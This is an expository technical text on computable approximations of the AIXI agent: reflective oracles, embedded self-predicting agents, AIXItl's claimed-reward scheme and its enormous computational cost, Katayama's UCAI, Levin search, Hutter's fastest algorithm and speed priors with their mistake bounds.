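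The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues solve it by using the class of everything that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This class includes all computable environments and strategies, the Bayesian mixture over the class, and the best policy for that mixture. A reflective version of AIXI can therefore give positive weight to worlds containing other reflective AIXIs.

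This doesn't guarantee that such agents play well. In an unknown game, a Bayesian agent may have one of the dogmatic priors described earlier. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. Each could win every round by adapting to the other, but neither does, because both expect to lose all future reward if they change. The first player therefore wins two thirds of the rounds.

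Thompson sampling avoids this, because it keeps exploring. If all agents use it over the reflective class, in any computable environment and for any ε > 0, the probability that each agent is playing within ε of its best reply tends to 1. The agents don't need to know what game they are in or how many other agents there are. But like asymptotic optimality, this standard doesn't count past damage, so agents can meet it even after ruining each other's prospects.

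In known repeated games, agents don't need to explore deliberately. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper didn't fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one by constructing a single mixture strategy. For each strategy in the class, the mixture gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that strategy gives it. A player who expects this mixture from each opponent can learn to predict any strategy in the class. The construction is self-referential because the program for the mixture has to query the oracle about its own probabilities.

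Players with these beliefs who always choose a best reply eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, that means playing at random, although a Bayesian agent never needs to randomise to do its best. The randomness comes from the oracle, which may answer at random when two actions are equally good. None of these convergence theorems limits how many cycles the agents need to converge.

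### Approximating a reflective oracle

Kakutani's theorem shows that a reflective oracle exists but not how to find one. Leike and colleagues found a procedure that approaches one. It lists all possible queries and looks for answers to the first $k$ of them, with each probability of a yes rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. To test a candidate set of answers, it runs the programs in those queries for at most $k$ steps and checks whether their behaviour so far violates either of the two conditions. If the candidate passes, the procedure tries to extend it to $k+1$ queries with finer rounding. If no extension passes, it goes back and changes an earlier answer.

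Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the procedure can return to that stage only finitely often. Its answer to any given query therefore eventually stops changing, and the final answers together form a reflective oracle, which makes that oracle limit computable. But the search is too large to be practical, since ten queries with programs that run for ten steps already give about $10^{30}$ candidates.

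The theorem establishes that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, but Wyeth and colleagues note that some others are not. For instance, an oracle's answers about programs that never stop can encode an arbitrarily complicated sequence.

With a suitable oracle, reflective AIXI is limit computable even though it chooses exactly optimal actions. Leike and Hutter showed limit computability only for an ε-optimal version of ordinary AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) concludes that reflective AIXI suggests an effective way to approximate AIXI. That is generous, since the two agents solve slightly different problems. Reflective AIXI removes the hardest questions by using the oracle to fill in missing percepts for programs that are stuck.

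### Agents that predict their own actions

Sharing an oracle lets an agent model others like itself, but reflective AIXI still treats its own choices as coming from outside the world. Researchers call an agent embedded if it treats itself as part of the environment. One simple way to try this is to have AIXI predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and show what can go wrong without a reflective oracle.

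Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an environment in which the reward is 1 if the agent outputs a 1 and 0 if it outputs a 0. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. For joint AIXI, there is a sequence of actions along which the total probability it has given to the correct rewards shrinks to zero. The sequence can't be computable, but neither are AIXI's actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. They also prove that rescaling the predicted probabilities to add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment, but whether this works in environments with noise is still unknown. With a reflective oracle, the problem disappears, because the agent's actions are no harder to compute than its hypotheses.

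*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, combines the two ideas. Wyeth's agent uses a reflective oracle to predict its actions and percepts together. It plans only one action ahead and predicts its later actions instead of choosing them in advance. In the post's example, a robot is cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, whereas Wyeth's agent can learn that it doesn't do what it plans there.

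The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself when it should. In another of the post's examples, it can reach a better island by jumping into the water and swimming, but it could also let itself sink. If staying put is worth 0.9, arriving 1 and drowning 0, the agent jumps only if it is more than 90% sure that it will then swim. If it stays put, it may never learn that it would have swum. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself is nearly optimal, but later added a note that the proof is broken and that he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

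*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles to build agents that predict themselves, with an emphasis on cooperation. A world with two copies of the same agent has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated agents, so the universal prior gives it more weight. An agent that predicts its own actions can then treat its choices as evidence about what similar agents will do.

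This changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability $s$, cooperating is worth $3s$ and defecting is worth $5-4s$, so it cooperates if $s$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* would defect, because they count only what their action causes, and cooperating doesn't make the other player cooperate. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is rational, and the oracle doesn't settle the question because both kinds of agent can use it.

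### Each question still takes one step

A reflective oracle removes the imbalance between AIXI and its world, but it gives both enormous computing power. It must answer correctly about any program that stops, however long the program runs. To break the RSA encryption described earlier, an agent could ask about a program that finds the smaller prime by trial division and outputs one of its bits. The question takes one step, even though the divisions would take a real computer impossibly long. About 1,000 questions, one per bit, would reveal the whole prime.

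The oracle also reduces the time an agent needs for prediction. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor that draws a program at random, keeps it with the probability that it would have produced the history so far, and otherwise starts again. For a history with a probability of $2^{-1000}$, this takes $2^{1000}$ attempts on average. But an agent can ask the oracle about the procedure instead of running it, and ten questions are enough to find the probability of the next bit to within a thousandth.

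If each question to the oracle counts as one step of computation, reflective AIXI needs only a short, finite time per action. We can't infer from this how long a real computer would take, because it would have to do the oracle's work itself. The players still act in turns or simultaneously, and the next cycle starts only after everyone has chosen, so nobody can win by thinking faster. In matching pennies between two real programs, the one with the faster computer might simulate its opponent in time and win every round, but in the model both are always equally well informed.

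The people who developed the theory accept this. In the slides for the 2015 paper, Fallenstein notes that "the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles" and that real predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts. Wyeth and Hutter call the unlimited computation a serious limitation of reflective AIXI. Wyeth no longer believes the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computation, because an agent with this much computing power would have no use for a calculator or a scratchpad.

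Replacing the oracle with the search that approximates it would bring back the time needed for computation. Two agents that stop the search at different times may also get different answers to the same question, and then they no longer share the oracle that made their predictions about each other consistent.

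## AIXItl, the version with a time limit per action

Hutter accepted that computation time matters in the real world, so he designed AIXItl. It is supposed to be at least as good as every program that is at most $l$ bits long and uses at most $t$ computing steps per cycle. AIXItl needs no oracle, so an ordinary computer could run it, given enough time.

### Why AIXItl needs more time than its rivals

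Hutter assumes that some program, on a powerful enough computer, behaves intelligently while using a reasonable number of steps per cycle. He considers this assumption the basis of all AI research. Nobody has to know which program does this, as long as it falls within the limits on program length and time per cycle.

The ideal agent would also stay within $t$ steps and be at least as intelligent as every other program that does. Hutter writes that the field would reach its final goal with such an agent, but he suspects that none exists. He points to a similar result about prediction, that no probability distribution a computer can calculate within a given time is universal for all the others.

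If two programs each need all $t$ steps to suggest an action, an agent that runs both to compare their suggestions needs at least $2t$ steps. There are about $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits, so running them all takes about $2^l \cdot t$ steps. Hutter therefore aimed for an agent slower than competing programs by a constant factor of $2^l$.

Hutter compares running every program to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually types Shakespeare. The hard part is recognising which program suggests the best action, and he regards his solution to that problem as the real contribution.

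### A universal prior with a time limit

Hutter first tried limiting the environments. He replaced the universal prior with a mixture of only those environment programs $\rho$ that are at most $l$ bits long and calculate their probabilities within $t$ steps:

$$\xi^{tl}(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\rho \,:\, \ell(\rho)\le l,\; t(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

Program C may never produce a percept, but the agent drops it after $t$ steps. The sum is finite, so a computer can calculate it and use it for expectimax.

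Suppose there are $|A|$ possible actions and $|E|$ possible percepts, and the agent looks $h$ cycles ahead. Choosing an action then takes on the order of

$$|A|^h\,|E|^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t$$

steps. An agent that already knows its environment and searches the whole tree needs about $|A|^h\,|E|^h \cdot t$ steps. Not knowing the environment therefore costs a factor of $2^l$, just as Hutter had hoped.

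But Hutter rejected the result because it only compares the new agent with agents that search the whole tree by brute force. In chess, a position has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking two moves ahead for each player means examining about $35^4$, or 1.5 million, positions. Given a reasonable time limit, a program that only searches by brute force plays very poorly. Hutter concluded that even if the factor of $2^l$ didn't matter, beating such players would be practically useless. The result doesn't cover good chess programs, which skip most of the tree.

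The comparison also leaves out programs that reuse their earlier work. For example, a chess program can keep its analysis of a position and continue from there after the opponent's reply. The agents in this comparison start again in every cycle, and Hutter doubts that any practically interesting AI system works that way.

Some environments also don't fit within the limits. Hutter expects the mixture to cover many classification and prediction tasks, in which the environment is easy to calculate. He is less hopeful that it will cover games against a sophisticated opponent or the chemistry of biomolecules.

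### Programs that rate their own actions

AIXItl puts the limits on policies instead. It runs all the policy programs within the limits and takes the action suggested by the one with the highest rating. The ideal rating for a program $p$ after a history $h$ would be its unnormalised expected reward if it chose every action from then on:

$$W_p(h) = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,\big[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,\big]$$

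The sum runs over all environment programs $q$ that fit the history, however long or slow, and the rewards are those $p$ would receive from $q$.

No computer can calculate $W_p$ exactly, so every policy program has to output an estimate of it along with its action. Hutter calls this estimate the claimed reward. A useless program could output an enormous claim, so AIXItl admits a program only if there is a proof that its claim never exceeds $W_p$, whatever the history.

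Such proofs exist because a computer can approach $W_p$ from below if rewards are never negative. A policy program can run some environment programs for a fixed number of steps and claim only the weighted rewards they have produced. The claim is valid by construction, so a proof only has to show that the program works this way.

In the two-lever example, a policy program that always pulls left can claim a value of 2.25 by counting only environment programs A and B. If C eventually produces its percepts, the true value is 5.25 and the claim is still valid, so the policy program doesn't have to determine whether C is stuck.

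### The algorithm

AIXItl has a third limit, $l_P$, which is the maximum length of a proof in bits. It begins with a set-up phase:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it encodes a proof, in a fixed system of formal logic, that some program never claims too much. Keep the programs for which there is a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Modify the remaining programs so that any of them that hasn't produced a claim and an action after $t$ steps in a cycle stops, with a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action.

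It then repeats the following steps in every interaction cycle:

4. Run all the remaining programs on the actual history. Each continues from where it stopped in the previous cycle, so it can reuse its earlier work.
5. Find the program with the highest claim.
6. Output that program's action.
7. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives a program that runs out of time a claim of minus infinity instead of 0, so AIXItl follows it only if every other program has also run out of time.

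The program that selects AIXItl's action can change from one cycle to the next. Every program therefore receives the actions AIXItl actually took, even if that program would have selected different ones, and has to continue from there.

### The theorem and its cost

The optimality theorem covers any program $p$ that meets three conditions:

- It is at most $l$ bits long.
- It uses at most $t$ steps per cycle.
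- Some proof of at most $l_P$ bits establishes that it never claims too much.

For every such program $p$, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as $p$'s own in every cycle and after every history, because AIXItl runs $p$ along with the others and adopts the highest claim. Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than $p$ in this sense.

AIXItl itself is a small program, because apart from a fixed block of code it only has to store the three limits. But it is extremely slow:

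| Phase | Computing steps |
|---|---|
| Set-up, once | on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ |
| Each interaction cycle | on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ |

Take $l = 100$ bits, which is about twelve characters of text, and $t = 10^9$ steps. AIXItl may then need about $1.3 \times 10^{39}$ steps per action. A computer that carries out $10^{18}$ steps per second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would take 40 trillion years, or almost 3,000 times the age of the universe. Each of its rivals would need a billionth of a second on the same machine. (The true figure could be lower, since programs without a proof drop out during the set-up.)

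Each additional bit in $l$ doubles the time. For AIXItl to act once per second on this computer with the same $t$, its programs could be at most 29 bits long, which is less than four characters. A one-megabyte program has about 8 million bits, and for that length the factor $2^l$ has more than two million digits.

The set-up takes even longer, because a proof about a program has to include the program and is usually much longer. Proofs of only 1,000 bits would take about $10^{307}$ steps to check. AIXItl would then have to act about $10^{268}$ times before it had spent as long acting as it spent on the set-up.

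Hutter acknowledges both problems and adds that the set-up limits the practical significance of the time per cycle. He returns to the example of RSA encryption. With enough set-up time, AIXItl could factor a public key once and then easily decrypt every later message, but he says that no practical amount of time would be enough. One way AIXItl could do this is by including a policy program that already contains one of the primes. For a 2,048-bit key, the prime alone takes up about 1,024 bits, so $2^l$ would exceed $10^{308}$, and trial division would be no slower.

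In the conference paper, Hutter is more hopeful about very small problems, and suggests that AIXItl might work in toy environments such as the prisoner's dilemma. Levin search, an older method that divides computing time among all programs, has the same large factor, yet researchers have applied it successfully to a variety of problems. For anything larger, Hutter proposes finding programs and proofs with cleverer methods, such as genetic algorithms or advanced theorem provers. He concedes that this moves the problem of AI to a different level without solving it in practice.

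### What AIXItl approaches as the limits grow

Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" if $l$, $t$ and $l_P$ all increase without bound. The lever example illustrates why. If C never produces a percept, starting with the right lever is worth 2.75 and starting with the left is worth 2.25. With large enough limits, some program that starts with the right lever will have a claim above 2.25. No admissible program that starts with the left lever can match that claim, so AIXItl pulls the right lever at those limits and any larger ones, as AIXI does.

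The argument works whenever the horizon is finite and one action is strictly best. If several actions tie for best, the highest claim may keep switching between them, which is the difficulty Leike and Hutter found for AIXI itself.

In general, no algorithm can compute how large the limits must be for AIXItl to agree with AIXI after a given history. For the limits a user chooses, the theorem guarantees only that AIXItl's claimed expected reward is high.

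### High claims and low rewards

AIXItl can make higher claims than another program and still collect less reward. Suppose there are only two environment programs, A and B, and AIXItl chooses between two policy programs, P and Q. P always pulls the left lever and claims the exact value of doing so. Q pulls the right lever first and then whichever lever has turned out to be better. In the first cycle, Q claims 2.75, which is also exact, and P claims 2.25, so AIXItl follows Q.

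Suppose Q runs out of time in the second cycle, so its claim is 0. AIXItl then switches to P and pulls the left lever. If the first reward was 8, pulling the right lever again would have brought another 8, but AIXItl gets only 3. Its expected total is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 11, or about 5.67, which is less than the 6 that P would have collected on its own.

AIXItl still counts as at least as intelligent as P, because its claim was higher in the first cycle and equal in the second. But its first claim was too high given how it acted afterwards. A claim of 2.75 corresponds to an expected total of 7.33, which is what Q would have earned if it had kept choosing the actions and finished on time. AIXItl can therefore overrate itself, although it would disqualify any program that did the same.

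With higher limits, AIXItl might have a program that makes the right choice in the second cycle and claims its full value, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for any particular limits. Hutter recognises the related difficulty that programs must be able to continue strategies that other programs began. He compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through. He expects less trouble if the world consists of loosely connected episodes, because AIXItl can then change programs between episodes.

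A program can also choose excellent actions without being able to justify them. Anyone could make such a program admissible by having it always claim 0, which is easy to prove valid. But AIXItl would then ignore it whenever another program made a positive claim, however poor that program's action was. Hutter doubts that good decisions beyond a certain level of complexity ever come without some justification, but he admits that it may be impossible to turn this justification into a good estimate of $W_p$ in a reasonable time. For example, a chess player might justify a move by pointing to a weak pawn, but that doesn't give a lower bound on expected reward under the universal prior.

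Even a program that models its world well can have difficulty making high claims. Most of $W_p$ may come from environment programs that are short but very slow. Suppose a slow environment program has 100 bits, and a faster one that produces the same percepts has 150. A policy program that can run only the faster one in time can count only the faster one's weight, which is about $10^{15}$ times smaller. Hutter's remedy is to prove that the two environment programs are equivalent, so that the policy program can count the weight of the short one without running it. But some valid claims have no proof, or only proofs longer than $l_P$.

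Hutter writes that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, apart from a very large constant factor in time. This conclusion is too strong, because it would follow only if the program also claimed high expected reward and had a short enough proof of its claims, and if switching between programs did no damage.

### A limit that AIXItl itself exceeds

AIXItl may use $2^l$ times as many steps per action as any program the theorem compares it with. Suppose AIXItl and another program each get $10^{18}$ steps per action. AIXItl can use them to compare programs of up to 29 bits that take $10^9$ steps each. The other program can be any length and spend all $10^{18}$ steps on one good method, and the theorem doesn't cover it. AIXItl is therefore not computation-time optimal in the sense defined earlier.

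The difference comes from the time it takes to choose between programs, which Hutter counts as part of AIXItl's running time but not against the limit $t$. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses a stricter rule for agents that can do only a limited amount of work, counting reading observations, updating beliefs and deciding what to compute as part of that work. Bounded optimality also counts the computation an agent uses to think.

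The limit also applies to each cycle separately. A chess program might divide its time unevenly, as a good player does with a chess clock, using $0.1t$ steps on each of nine moves and $5t$ steps on a critical one. It averages $0.59t$ steps per move, but AIXItl would cut it off in the critical position, where the extra computation was most valuable.

AIXItl still assumes that the environment waits for each action. In the example with 100 bits, a rival's answer after a billionth of a second and AIXItl's answer after 40 trillion years each count as one cycle, and the next percept doesn't depend on how long the answer took. Hutter writes that blind search makes his agent inferior to human thinking "only" in computation time, not in the quality of its outputs. In traffic, computation time and output quality can't be separated, because an action that arrives too late is a bad action.

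Computing can also affect the world in other ways, such as by producing heat. Critics of AIXItl have described a game between a machine and a partner who can measure its temperature. If both cooperate, each gets 2. The machine can get 3 by exploiting a cooperating partner, who then gets nothing, but working out how takes a long calculation that heats the machine. The partner defects whenever the machine is hot, and if the partner defects, each gets 1.

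A small program that simply cooperates stays cool and gets 2. AIXItl runs all its programs in every cycle, so it is always hot and gets 1. Even if it takes its action from the small program, running the others has already produced the heat. This holds as long as the partner sticks to the rule. A sensible partner might learn to ignore the temperature, since arguably nobody can infer a machine's plans from its heat if it is always hot. Hutter's environments receive only the agent's actions, so none of them could contain a partner who responds to the agent's temperature.

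### Katayama's computable variants

Susumu Katayama of the University of Miyazaki proposed a different way to make AIXI computable in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*. His agent, Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI), requires environment programs to be written in a language in which every program finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus, a notation for functions whose rules exclude endless loops. A program like C can't exist in such a language. UCAI sets no limit on how long the environment programs are or how long they run.

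There are still infinitely many environment programs, but the agent can work through them in order of weight. If the total reward is at most 16 and the programs it hasn't yet considered have a combined weight of at most 1/1,024, those programs can change the value of an action by at most 1/64. A computer can confirm both upper and lower bounds on the value of an action here, whereas with AIXI it can in general confirm only lower bounds.

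Katayama represents the resulting real numbers as endless streams of digits and computes each digit only when it is needed. With ordinary binary digits, the computer might never be able to output the first digit of a sum such as 0.01010… + 0.00101…, because a later carry could change it. Katayama therefore also allows the digit −1, so the computer can output a 1 early and correct it with a later −1.

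Ties remain a problem because comparing two equal streams never ends. Katayama replaces the least significant digits of each program's prior probability with random ones, so exact ties have probability zero. He proves that the agent then finds its best action in finite time with probability 1. Without the random digits, a computer can still calculate the value of every action to any precision.

The claim that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl depends on what $t$ and $l$ limit. Katayama describes them as limits on environment programs. If they were, UCAI's class of environments would be larger, because a typed lambda calculus can simulate any Turing machine with a time limit. But limits of that kind belong to the time-limited mixture that Hutter abandoned. In AIXItl, $t$ and $l$ limit policies, and the standard for judging the policies' claims includes every computable environment.

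UCAI's class is smaller than that. By the diagonal argument described earlier, no program in UCAI's language can produce a certain environment built around a copy of UCAI. A computer could run that environment, because UCAI is computable.

UCAI also lacks AIXItl's one firm guarantee about time, a known maximum number of steps per action. A program that is certain to finish can still take longer than any limit chosen in advance, and the closer two actions are in value, the more programs the agent has to run to determine which is better. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a survey, accepts that UCAI may be stronger than AIXItl but objects that it has the same problem with computation time. UCAI is arguably worse in this respect, since nobody can say beforehand how long its next action will take.

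## Counting the running time of hypotheses

AIXItl cuts off any program that exceeds its time limit, while UCAI lets every program run for as long as it needs. Another approach sets no limit but gives slow programs a smaller share of the computing time in a search or a smaller weight in a prediction. The computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced such a search in 1973, and Jürgen Schmidhuber later turned the idea into an alternative to the universal prior.

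### Levin search

Levin search is for problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, such as factoring a number. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of $l$ bits a fraction $2^{-l}$ of the computing time. Whenever a program outputs a candidate, the search checks it, and it stops at the first correct one. If a program $p$ needs $t(p)$ steps to find a solution, including the check, it gets that many steps once the whole search has used

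$$2^{l(p)} \cdot t(p)$$

steps. Here is a small invented case with three programs:

| Program | Length | Share of the time | Steps it needs | Total steps when it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Q | 8 bits | 1/256 | 10 | 2,560 |
| R | 2 bits | 1/4 | never finishes | never |

The search stops after 2,560 steps with Q's solution. By then P has had 320 steps and R has had 640. R is like program C in the lever example, but it can't hold up the search because it never gets more than a quarter of the time, so nobody has to find out whether R would ever stop.

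The factor $2^l$ depends on the program, not on the size of the problem. Any other factoring method is one of the programs Levin search runs, so Levin search is slower than that method by at most a constant factor, however large the numbers get. For a 1,000-bit program, that constant is about $10^{301}$.

The check must also require only computation. An agent often has no such check. For example, the only way to find out whether a code opens a lock is to try it, which uses up an interaction cycle. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, lists reinforcement learning among the problems that Levin search can't handle. He also lists matrix multiplication, for which, as far as he knew, checking a product took as long as computing it.

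### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's own algorithm doesn't need a quick check, and it replaces the factor $2^l$ with 5. The user specifies a function, for example by supplying a slow program for it. The algorithm then does three things in parallel:

- It spends a tenth of its time going through all possible proofs. Whenever a proof shows that some program computes the specified function within some time bound, it adds the program and the bound to a list.
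- It spends another tenth calculating what the bounds on the list amount to for the current input, sharing this time among them as in Levin search.
- It spends the remaining four fifths running the program with the lowest bound found so far. It runs the program for 1 step, then starts again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches to a better program at a restart if it has found one.

For every program $p$ with a provable time bound $t_p(x)$ on input $x$, the algorithm finishes within

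$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

steps, where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound. Only one program at a time gets most of the computing, which is why the large factor disappears from the first term. The search for proofs doesn't depend on the input, so its cost is a constant that the algorithm adds instead of multiplying by.

The standard way to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ steps. Suppose an undiscovered method needs only $n^2 \log n$ steps, and that this could be proved. Hutter's algorithm would take at most 5 times as long as that method on large enough matrices, even though nobody had discovered it.

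The difficulty is in "large enough", because the constant $c_p$ is roughly $40 \cdot 2^{L+1} \cdot L^2$ for a proof of $L$ bits. A proof of only 1,000 bits adds about $10^{309}$ steps. If the user needs the function repeatedly, the algorithm can keep its proofs from one input to the next. The other constant, $d_p$, is also exponential in the length of the program and its bound. It matters little when the bound is easy to calculate, but some programs have no bound that is easier to calculate than running the program, and for those the large factor still matters.

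The restriction to provable programs is essential. Manuel Blum showed in the 1960s that some problems have no fastest program, because every program for them has a much faster rival. Hutter avoids this by competing only with programs that come with proofs. He could lower the factor of 5 to just above 4 but no further. (Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, reports a factor just above 1, which is better than anything Hutter's paper proves.)

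The algorithm can't speed up AIXI, since no program computes AIXI's actions. It could in principle speed up AIXItl. But Schmidhuber suggests that one may regard Levin's and Hutter's methods as "academic exercises", which show how little a constant-factor guarantee can mean in practice.

### Weighting programs by speed

Schmidhuber first described a speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, a report from 2000. It came out of a modified Levin search that computes all possible universes side by side. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that is easier to write down:

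$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum runs over all programs $p$ whose output begins with the string $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to write $x$. A program's weight is 1 divided by the number of steps Levin search needs to reach its output. Adding one bit to a program's length halves its weight, as does doubling its running time.

Schmidhuber's original prior, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, works in phases. In phase $i$, every program of up to $i$ bits runs for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps, and each program that writes $x$ in that time contributes $2^{-i}\cdot 2^{-\ell(p)}$. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, this gives a program the weight $2^{-2\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$.

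In the lever example, program A had a weight of 1/4 and program B a weight of 1/8. If A takes 100 steps to produce its percepts and B takes 10, their weights under $S_{Kt}$ become 1/400 and 1/80, so B is now five times as probable as A instead of half as probable. Program C had a weight of 1/2. If it has run for a million steps without output, it can contribute at most 1/2,000,000, which is 1/30,000 of the combined weight of A and B. Speed priors are computable because a computer can stop running programs like C and still bound the resulting error.

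Schmidhuber also defined an agent called AIS, which is AIXI with the universal prior replaced by his speed prior.

### What the penalty costs in data

The counting argument for Solomonoff's predictor carries over: each wrong guess removes at least half of the remaining weight, so at most $2^{-m}$ is left after $m$ mistakes. If the true program has $l$ bits and takes $t$ steps to write the sequence so far, it still contributes $2^{-l}/t$. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

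$$l + \log_2 t$$

under $S_{Kt}$ and at most $2l + \log_2 t$ under $S_{\text{Fast}}$, compared with $l$ for Solomonoff's predictor. If $t$ grows no faster than some power of the length $n$ of the sequence, $\log_2 t$ grows like $\log n$. This is the result of Filan and colleagues for sequences without noise: both predictors make at most logarithmically many errors if some program can write the sequence in polynomial time.

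Suppose a 100-bit program needs $n^2$ steps to write $n$ bits. Over the first million bits, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, the $S_{Kt}$ predictor at most 139, and the $S_{\text{Fast}}$ predictor at most 239. Over a billion bits, the limits for $S_{Kt}$ and $S_{\text{Fast}}$ each rise by only 20.

The two speed priors differ more when the environment is noisy. For $S_{Kt}$, Filan and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as Hutter's loss bound, with the complexity of the environment replaced by a term that grows like $\log n$. The bound applies if a program can calculate the environment's probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time. They found no useful bound for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and suspect that none holds. A program that writes one particular sequence of 1,000 coin flips usually needs about 1,000 bits. Before the division by time, $S_{Kt}$ counts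 this length once and gives the program a weight of about $2^{-1000}$, the sequence's true probability. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ counts it twice and gives about $2^{-2000}$, a weight that falls further below the true probability with every flip.

Counting running time weakens the limit on mistakes much more for slow sequences. If the shortest program takes $2^n$ steps to write $n$ bits and no faster program exists, the limit for $S_{Kt}$ is $l + n$ mistakes in $n$ guesses, which any predictor satisfies. Solomonoff's predictor still makes at most $l$. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) finds a related effect. Under the speed prior, the probability that further search will turn up a better compression of some data is practically zero, so a learner that held this prior would have little reason to look for deeper patterns.

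### What it gains in time

To approximate either prior, Filan and colleagues run the phases one after another and stop when the programs not yet counted could change the estimate only slightly. After $k$ phases, the uncounted part of $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is at most $2^{-k}$. Getting it below a thousandth takes 10 phases and 18,434 steps.

For $S_{Kt}$, their limit on the uncounted part is only $2/(k+1)$. There are $2^{k+1}$ programs of $k+1$ bits, and if all of them finished as soon as they had been read, they would together still contribute $1/(k+1)$. Getting below a thousandth then takes 1,999 phases, or about $10^{605}$ steps. (This is what the known method needs, and a better one may exist.)

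In practice the required precision is far higher, because the probability of a long history is tiny. This is how the predictors compare:

| | Solomonoff's predictor | $S_{Kt}$ | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most mistakes in the million-bit example | 100 | 139 | 239 |
| Useful bound with noise | yes | yes, if the probabilities are quick to calculate | unknown |
| Time to compute, in general | not computable | at most doubly exponential | at most exponential |
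| Time along a sequence that a program can write in polynomial time | not computable | at most exponential | polynomial |

In the example, the predictors lose at most 39 or 139 more guesses in a million than Solomonoff's limit allows, a small loss for becoming computable. But the practical gain in time is also small. For a history of just 100 bits, the general bound for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is at least $2^{200}$ steps, or about $10^{60}$. For $S_{Kt}$, the bound has more than $10^{29}$ digits.

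The last row of the table looks better because its bound is polynomial. If a short, fast program writes the sequence, the history has a fairly high probability under $S_{\text{Fast}}$, so the predictor needs only a few phases. The predictor also has to evaluate the continuation that doesn't happen, but a slightly longer program can copy the sequence up to bit $n$ and then write the wrong bit, which keeps that continuation from being too improbable. However, the polynomial contains the factor $2^{2l}$, so for the 100-bit program and a million bits, the bound exceeds $10^{72}$ steps.

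Weights with and without the time penalty can both be computed for very short programs. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) enumerates programs up to a maximum length in a tiny language with five instructions and a halt symbol. It records both kinds of weight, uses them to calculate ideal answers, and compares language models' answers with these.

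### A diagonal argument with a clock

No method can compute either speed prior in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues prove this by adding a time limit to the diagonal argument that shows Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable.

No program can calculate $S_{Kt}$ in polynomial time. If one could, a second program that always writes the bit with the lower probability under $S_{Kt}$ would also need only polynomial time. The $S_{Kt}$ predictor should then make only logarithmically many mistakes on the second program's output, but it would get every bit wrong, which is a contradiction. For example, if the second program has 1,000 bits and takes $n^3$ steps to write $n$ bits, the limit for the first 2,000 bits is 1,032 mistakes, but the predictor would make 2,000. The proof allows for approximate probabilities, and a similar one works for $S_{\text{Fast}}$.

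The fast computation of $S_{\text{Fast}}$ along easy sequences doesn't contradict this, because the sequence it fails to predict isn't easy. Filan and colleagues point out that speed priors and Solomonoff's predictor each succeed on a class of sequences and therefore can't belong to that class. Solomonoff's predictor succeeds on all computable sequences and is incomputable, while the speed priors succeed on sequences computable in polynomial time and take longer than that to compute. Restricting the class can make the predictor computable, but it always needs more computation than the sequences it predicts.

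Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that if a polynomial limit on time and a logarithmic limit on program length are fixed beforehand, a polynomial-time predictor can handle every environment within those limits. Its guarantee doesn't cover environments that need a larger polynomial, whereas $S_{Kt}$ covers all polynomials at once.

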